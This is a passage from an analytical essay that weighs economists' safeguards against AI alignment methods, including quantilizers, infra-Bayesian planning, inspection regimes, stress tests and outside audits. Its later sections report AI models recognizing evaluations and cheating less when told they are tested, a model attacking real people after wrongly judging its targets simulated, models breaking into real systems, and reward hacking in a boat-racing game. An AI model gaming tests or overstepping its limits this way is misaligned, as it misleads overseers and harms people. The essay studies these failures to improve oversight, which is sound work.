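and ask what happens to the true value as someone selects for ever higher scores. Suppose a rater scores an AI's answers, both the answers' quality and the rater's errors follow bell curves, and the two are unrelated. If quality has a variance of 4 and the errors a variance of 1, the selected answers' true value is about 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of a very high cutoff. The score becomes less and less informative among the top answers, but raising the cutoff still improves them. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign.

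The result is different if enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare, for instance because a few answers fool the rater completely. The highest scores are then mainly due to error. If the errors are unrelated to quality, selecting more strictly for high scores eventually stops improving quality. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, worse answers tend to have larger errors, and the true value falls towards its minimum as the score rises.

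Maier and colleagues argue that the harmful case is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that developers therefore need a principled limit on optimization. They are right to worry about the breaking point, but their claim about the default is weaker because it depends on how errors are distributed in real training. Majka and El-Mhamdi propose measuring that distribution, which would be more useful than further argument about the law in general.

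*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) studies people who fake the inputs to a prediction model. Suppose the model adds b points for each unit of some input, a person values each point at 1, and faking x units costs x²/2. The person gains by faking more until the next unit would cost b, so they fake b units and add b² points to their score. Halving b cuts this distortion to a quarter, which is a reason to penalize large coefficients such as b, as the standard statistical method of ridge regression does. But that penalty is inappropriate if the cost depends on the percentage by which people change an input. The right defence therefore depends on what manipulation costs, which developers may not know for a system that finds its own ways to score well.

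Even an accurate forecast can mislead if it influences the outcome. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces this concern to a 1928 thesis by the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Perdomo proves that forecasters can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, even when the predictions affect those outcomes. He also shows that such predictions can be useless. For example, students might always pass if a forecaster says they will, always fail if told they will fail, and pass half the time if told their chances are 50%. A forecaster who gives everyone 50% is perfectly calibrated but tells them nothing. Predicting that everyone will pass would be more accurate and better for the students. Forecasts of AI behaviour can have similar effects if developers retrain their models in response.

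### Repeatable experiments and missing subjects

AI developers can train two copies of a model under different rules, compare them, and repeat the comparison if someone doubts the result. A central bank can't run an equivalent experiment, because it can't give half its households a different history. Hadfield and Koh add that experiments on AI agents are cheap and that researchers can make the stakes resemble those in real use, which is hard to do with human subjects.

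Developers can also make their systems more like the idealized model. Training made small language models more consistent decision-makers, at least on familiar kinds of problem, whereas nobody can train a country's population to have rational expectations. An idealization of AI systems that is false today may therefore become more accurate because developers chose to build towards it.

Economists also have the advantage of studying something that changes more slowly. Households in 2030 will resemble those of 2010 much more closely than an AI system in 2030 will resemble one from 2020. Hadfield and Koh warn that what researchers know about present agents may not hold for later ones. The most important alignment experiments would need systems that don't exist yet, and some of those experiments would be dangerous to run.

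The fields also differ in how much people use their models. Central banks have consulted DSGE models, along with other models, before making decisions. Hadfield and Koh write that developers build an AI agent by training a network to predict text, adjusting it in several further stages, and adding filters and hidden instructions. None of these steps requires AIXI or a money-pump argument, although reinforcement learning shares some mathematics with the theory of ideal agents. An error in that theory is therefore unlikely to spoil a product directly, but it can still mislead people about which dangers to study or which laws to pass. Developers also rarely use the theory to make predictions, so it lacks the record of errors that central banks built up from their forecasts.

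### Earlier loans from economics

Alignment researchers had already borrowed from another part of economics, the study of delegation. In a principal-agent problem, one person (the principal) hires another (the agent) who has different interests and whose work is hard to observe. An agency rent is whatever the agent gains from this beyond the minimum needed to get the work done.

Suppose a project succeeds 90% of the time if a worker makes an effort that costs him 40, and 50% of the time if he doesn't. The employer sees only the result, and can't fine him for failure. A bonus must be at least 100 to make the effort worthwhile, since effort raises his chance of getting it by 40 percentage points. He then receives 90 on average, which leaves him a rent of 50 after subtracting the cost of his effort. If the project succeeds only 10% of the time without effort, a bonus of 50 is enough and the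 rent falls to 5. If the worker can afford to buy the project in advance, the employer can set a price that leaves him no rent.

The economist Robin Hanson used this literature to argue against a scenario by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI systems gradually gain influence at humanity's expense. Hanson took the scenario to require enormous agency rents, and said that anyone who claims AI differs radically from the cases economists have studied must argue for it. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined whether the literature supports Hanson and found little evidence in it either way. Christiano told them that his scenario needs only ordinary rents, which AI systems accumulate and later use outside any job they were doing. Economists' models cover the size of the rent but not what the agent does with it.

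Carlier and Davidson also found that the models are brittle, as the worker's example suggests, and suited to other situations. They found only two papers in which the agent reasons better than the principal. Most models assume that courts enforce contracts and that the principal knows everything the agent could do. A model with that last assumption can't show whether an AI will do something its designers never imagined, because it rules this out from the start. Stiglitz made the same complaint about the representative household. Hanson replied that people can object to unproven assumptions in any theory in any field. He is right about the general complaint, but these models leave out surprises, which are central to the scenario in question. Carlier and Davidson still thought new models could help estimate how large AI systems' rents might be.

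Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, borrowed the more modest idea that contracts never cover everything. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200, for example, has no clause for a hurricane that destroys the crop. Contract writers can't think of every case, find it costly to try, and can't always describe or verify what they want. Reward designers have the same difficulties. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable."

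Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. A court or a decent supplier knows what the parties would have wanted after a hurricane. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI that can fill gaps in the same way. They acknowledge that a human agent has his own interests, while an AI in principle gets its interests from its designers. But the AI and its designers still come into conflict when the stated reward differs from what people want.

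This idea borrowed from economics seems the more successful of the two. It explains why a problem keeps occurring and suggests where to look for help, without relying on an estimate that changes tenfold with one assumption. However, it assumes that the AI's actual goal is the written reward, which training doesn't guarantee.

### The quarrel over agent foundations

Researchers in agent foundations, a branch of alignment theory, try to work out mathematically what agents are and how to make powerful ones safe. Critics say the field has too little contact with evidence, much as Romer and Caballero said of macroeconomics. Alex Altair (2025), one of its researchers, replies in *Agent foundations* that he can't experiment on powerful agents, because they don't exist and would be dangerous if they did, and that existing AI models don't display what he wants to understand. He thinks the field lacks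 an understanding of what people already know, rather than data, and compares it to the theory of computation, which Alan Turing worked out in 1936 without running experiments. He adds that researchers in other branches of AI safety can usefully experiment on present models, because their questions are different.

In the longest reply to *Agent foundations*, a commenter objects that experiments show whether mathematics describes anything real. Researchers can study people and language models, the commenter argues, and a theory of agency that applies to neither gives little reason for confidence about the first dangerous AI. The commenter adds that computation may be a lucky exception, since most intuitive ideas never receive such a neat definition. Another commenter defends the approach by listing concepts that came largely from thought, including information theory and Einstein's work on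 simultaneity. The first commenter replies that those ideas succeeded because scientists later tested them and discarded others that failed. A third, Nate Showell, compares the field to string theory.

Altair's answers narrow the disagreement. He says he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality. He also says he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about present and near-future systems, but doesn't have one yet after about three years. A milder critic, in *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, asks researchers to state their assumptions explicitly, ideally as axioms, so that others can judge them, but doesn't object to abstract work itself.

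Altair is right that theory can come before experiments, and it would be unfair to demand a prediction from every unfinished idea. But Turing could check his definition against what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper. Researchers on agency can likewise check their theories against people, firms and language models, and tests on language models have already shown that parts of expected utility theory can fail. It is hard to see how a theory could predict the behaviour of near-future systems, as Altair hopes, if present ones are irrelevant to it.

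The critics sometimes expect too much from data. Before 2008, decades of statistics from calm years had led macroeconomists to leave finance out of their models. A theory of agents that fitted every language model of 2026 could likewise leave out something that matters in their successors.

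## Which of the economists' safeguards can alignment research use?

AI developers must decide whether to release a system before anyone has a reliable theory of agents, much as central banks set interest rates using models they doubt. Most of the economists' safeguards have some counterpart in alignment research. A few of these counterparts exist only as mathematics, but AI companies already use others for every major release.

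### Planning against a set of hypotheses

A Bayesian agent such as AIXI assigns a probability to each of many hypotheses about its world, and each hypothesis must specify exact probabilities for everything the agent might observe. The usual guarantees fail if none of the hypotheses describes the true world, and an embedded agent generally can't include one that does because the agent is smaller than its world.

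Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, lets a hypothesis be vague. Each hypothesis h is a whole set of probability distributions, and the agent picks the policy π that gives

max over π of Σ w(h) × [ min over P in h of E_P U(π) ]

where w(h) is the weight on hypothesis h. With only one hypothesis, this is Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility. If every set contains just one distribution, it is ordinary expected utility.

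Suppose an agent can bet one dollar at even odds on each digit in a string of 0s and 1s. The digits come in pairs. The second digit of every pair is 1, and the first comes from a computer much larger than the agent, which may be trying to beat it. A Bayesian agent must assign a probability to each first digit. If it bets on those probabilities and the computer outguesses it, it could lose $50 over 50 pairs, which would wipe out its winnings on the second digits. An infra-Bayesian agent can adopt the hypothesis "second digits are 1, and first digits could be anything". A bet on a first digit loses in the worst case, so the agent skips those bets and is certain to win $50 on the second digits.

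Kosoy and Appel also dealt with Sims's complaint that someone who assumes a new worst case for each decision can accept bets that are certain to lose. Their update rule tracks how well the agent would have done in situations that didn't arise, so the agent has no reason to abandon the plan that looked best at the start.

The theory is still far from working systems. It is mostly definitions and theorems, though in 2024 Kosoy published a learning algorithm for a simple kind of repeated choice, with a proven limit on how much the agent loses while it learns. A comment on *Modeling versus Implementation* describes how such theory might one day apply to trained networks. A network would supply suggestions, and researchers would prove that the whole system never does worse than doing nothing, however bad the suggestions are. This looks like the most practical route, because developers could keep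 the networks they have. But the proof requires a formal definition of "worse", and writing one is a large part of the alignment problem.

Alignment researchers also face the economists' problem of choosing which models to include. An agent that takes seriously the hypothesis that any email might set off a disaster will never send one. The weights in Kosoy's formula help, since a far-fetched hypothesis with a small weight has little influence if utilities are bounded, but they can't help with a danger that appears in none of the hypotheses.

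### Choosing from the best tenth

Brainard's policymaker makes smaller policy changes when he is unsure what their effects will be. In 2016, the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a comparable limit for AI, which she called a quantilizer. It starts from a distribution of ordinary behaviour, such as the actions a human worker might take. It ranks these actions by expected score, then picks one at random from the best fraction q.

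No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was before, so

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary behaviour

If ordinary behaviour has an expected harm of 0.001, choosing from its best 10% has an expected harm of at most 0.01. The method's main attraction is that the designers don't need to know what the harm is.

Suppose an AI has 1,000 equally likely plans, and one of them is a disaster with a harm of 1. The disastrous plan also has the highest score, perhaps because it exploits a mistake in the scoring. The other scores follow a bell curve.

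| The AI picks from | Average score, in standard deviations above ordinary | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| All plans | 0 | 0.1% |
| The best half | 0.8 | 0.2% |
| The best 10% | 1.8 | 1% |
| The best 1% | 2.7 | 10% |
| Only the best plan | 3.2 | 100% |

Most of the improvement in score comes early, before most of the danger. Taylor also proved that no other way of choosing achieves a higher expected score while keeping this limit for every possible kind of harm. A quantilizer is therefore also a worst-case rule, applied to possible harms instead of possible models.

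Developers already do something similar when they have a model write ten answers and keep the one with the highest rating. This makes each answer at most ten times as likely as in a single try, the same limit as q = 10%. More often, they penalize a model during training for drifting from an earlier version. The usual penalty is based on average drift, which protects much less against rare disasters. In the example, a system allowed as much average drift as the top-10% quantilizer could choose the disastrous plan about 43% of the time.

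The quantilizer's guarantee weakens when the AI makes many decisions. If each of 100 separate decisions has a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. The guarantee weakens even more for harmful plans with several steps. If a plan needs five steps, and ordinary workers take each step 1% of the time, a system that chooses each step from the best 10% could make the whole plan 100,000 times as likely. Designers can avoid this by applying the limit to whole plans, but then the system improves less on ordinary behaviour.

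Quantilizers are also poor at tasks that ordinary behaviour almost never accomplishes. If one human attempt in a million would solve a problem, a quantilizer that solves it reliably needs a q of about one in a million, which makes the limit on harm a million times looser. A company that wants new drugs or proofs will be tempted to loosen that limit.

### One measure and three kinds of agent

Levin, Wieland and Williams tested the same interest-rate rule in several models of the economy. Alignment researchers could likewise test a safety measure on several models of an agent. In an invented example, a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI agent, each with one chance to break a rule. Inspectors read the logs of a random 10% of the copies and shut down any that broke it. The company is deciding whether to inspect 20% instead.

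| Model of the agent | Inspect 10% | Inspect 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility maximizer that gains 5 if it gets away with it and loses 40 if shut down | All 1,000 break the rule, about 100 caught | None break the rule |
| Agent with incomplete preferences that doesn't rank shutdown against staying on | Anywhere from 0 to 1,000 break the rule | The same |
| Agent whose errors vary, and which breaks the rule by accident 1% of the time | About 10 break the rule, 1 caught | About 10 break the rule, 2 caught |

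If the maximizer breaks the rule, it has a 90% chance of gaining 5 and a 10% chance of losing 40. That is an average gain of 0.5, so it breaks the rule. If the chance of the loss were 20%, it would lose 4 on average, so it would follow the rule. The second agent has no preference about being shut down, so the threat needn't affect it, but for the same reason it won't give anything up to obstruct the inspectors. The third agent breaks the rule by accident, so a threat can't deter it.

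Someone who assumed the agent was a maximizer would double the inspections and consider the problem solved. Reviewing every risky action before it took effect would instead make all three agents safer, though it would slow the work. Economists look for this kind of result when they try a rule in several models, because it doesn't depend on knowing which model is right.

However, none of the agents in the table can tell which copies the inspectors will choose, and the inspectors always recognize a violation. A fourth agent that could tell when it was being inspected would pass any number of inspections. The four American models also shared a weakness, since they all assumed rational expectations.

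Economists can test a new policy rule on the models in Wieland's archive. Alignment researchers don't seem to have a similar archive. Levine describes a shared repository of open problems, research agendas and unpublished manuscripts, and building a collection of simple simulated agents alongside it would be an easy first step.

### Stress tests that the model recognizes

AI researchers can test their detection methods by deliberately building the failure they fear into a model. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its answers, did not. That December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a similar exercise that evaluated ten ways of detecting models that underperform on purpose. Bank regulators can't test their methods this way, because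 nobody will set up a bank with hidden losses for them to examine. However, a fault that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that training produces by accident.

Developers and outside groups also test models before release. Making the tests hard enough is one difficulty, as it was for the regulators who wrote the 2009 scenario. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

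A more serious difficulty is that models now often recognize tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

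A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting differently. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where this thought did change its behavior, and cheema (2026) discusses the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. For three earlier models the figure was between 32% and 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how these choices would have differed without the suspicion, which is the number that matters most to anyone who relies on the audit.

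*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured such an effect directly. Models were given a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, first without and then with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
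| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

This result comes from a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds more widely, a test that the newer model recognizes as a test could understate its cheating by a factor of about five.

Banks prepare for their tests too, but a regulator calculates a bank's losses from the loans and securities on its books, so the bank can't pass by behaving prudently for a day. Most AI tests measure behaviour, so a model that recognizes a test can pass by behaving well until it ends. A model's internal states are the closest equivalent to a bank's books, so the tools Anthropic used for its audit are more promising than attempts to make tests harder to recognize. Those attempts have to work on each new model, and models are getting better at recognizing tests.

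Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that safety questionnaires also assume that behaviour in some situations carries over to others. Even when researchers test a full agent, it may behave differently if it detects the test, which undermines this assumption.

Models also make the opposite mistake of treating real targets as simulated. In July 2026, during one of AISI's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model suspects it is in a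 simulation.

That is sound advice, but it makes the tests lopsided, because good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested is still weak evidence. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, but that the two organizations disagree about why. One explanation is better training, and the other is that the models knew they were being tested. Only better training would justify more trust in the newer models.

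### Outside audit

METR's work on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the nearest AI counterpart to Bernanke's review of the Bank of England. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

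*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of the report differed. The public version described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Both versions were literally accurate, so only someone with access to the private one could see what the public wording left out.

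An audit can uncover problems before the auditor has written anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests, and found three. While collecting material for METR, the company came across a set of transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

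METR's earlier comments also seem right in hindsight. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected that the argument in Anthropic's February report overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating it fully. In November METR was measuring such a speed-up, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

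Readers can't check much of this conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers go faster, which may well be true. The Federal Reserve also had reasons for keeping its stress-test models secret. METR could at least say where a redaction mattered.

The terms have varied between reviews. Anthropic could veto publication of the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it redacted nothing. It could also edit the summary of METR's unpaid pre-release evaluation of Mythos 5.1. An auditor that depends on a company for access has a reason to avoid offending it. METR's published disagreements suggest this hasn't silenced it so far, but a second auditor with the same access would be better evidence.

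### Scored predictions

Central banks learned how wrong their models were by comparing old forecasts with what happened, and researchers can do the same for AI. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's pace had increased by a factor of about 2, mostly because of AI, with a range of 1.3 to 3. So Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

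Mowshowitz also quotes a forecast that people can score later. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. If such forecasts are consistently too early or too late, forecasters can correct for the error, as economic forecasters once did by adjusting the constants in their equations.

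These forecasts are about how fast AI research moves, so they hardly test theories of AI systems' goals, but such theories could make predictions too. Suppose one theory gives a 90% chance that the extra line in peralice's experiment will at least halve a new model's cheating, and another gives it 10%. The result for Fable 5.1 favours the second theory by nine to one, and the result for Fable 5.2 favours the first by the same ratio. Ordinary updating would leave the two theories equally weighted. A prediction pool whose weights can change over time would give the first more weight, since the latest model is probably a better guide to the next.

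Two results are far too few for setting weights, and any record may go out of date quickly. Only four days after peralice wrote about models' failure to adjust their cheating, the result for Fable 5.2 contradicted the claim. Still, a theory that states its probabilities in advance can be shown to predict poorly, and most theories of ideal agents have not been exposed to that test.

### How much evidence would be enough?

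The quantilizer's guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of how harmful ordinary behaviour is. To show with 95% confidence that harm occurs in fewer than one action in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 harmless actions in a row. For one in a million, they need about three million. Companies have enough transcripts for that, but the actions have to resemble those the system will take later, and the worst harms may never have happened yet. If ordinary behaviour is already bad, the guaranteed limit on harm can exceed 100%, which rules nothing out. Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time in peralice's task, so the limit for its best 10% would be 340%.

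Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, quantitatively analyze a broader kind of test. They replace a single training goal with many separate requirements, each with its own data and pass mark. A self-driving car, for example, has one requirement for ordinary roads and another for rare hazards, and driving more smoothly on ordinary roads can't make up for hitting someone. Average forecasting records let accuracy in normal times offset failure in a crisis, so they counted against models that were useful only in a crisis.

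To find out whether a system has learned what its developers want, they test it on requirements it never trained on. They score it by the average violation, squared, on a scale from 0 to 1. To estimate how much worse the score is on new requirements than on the ones it trained on, within 0.1 and with 95% confidence, the paper's simplest method needs 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 test cases. When developers want more precision, a more sophisticated method needs fewer test cases than the simplest one.

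Test cases are easy to produce, but the new requirements must be drawn independently from everything the developers care about, and nobody has a full list of those things. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that choosing requirements that capture people's intentions remains an open problem. In a small example from Levine, a tool for proving inequalities passes its test on unseen problems because those problems reuse the training problems' standard forms, then fails when a mathematician needs a different form.

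Quantilizers, moving weights and tests on new requirements therefore need data that alignment research mostly lacks, especially records of how very capable systems behave when they believe nobody is testing them. Infra-Bayesian planning needs less data, but it needs better algorithms. Researchers could start trying safety measures on several simulated agents and publishing dated predictions now, and the predictions would slowly build up part of the missing record. Much of the evidence for outside audits already exists, but the companies would have to let more people see it.
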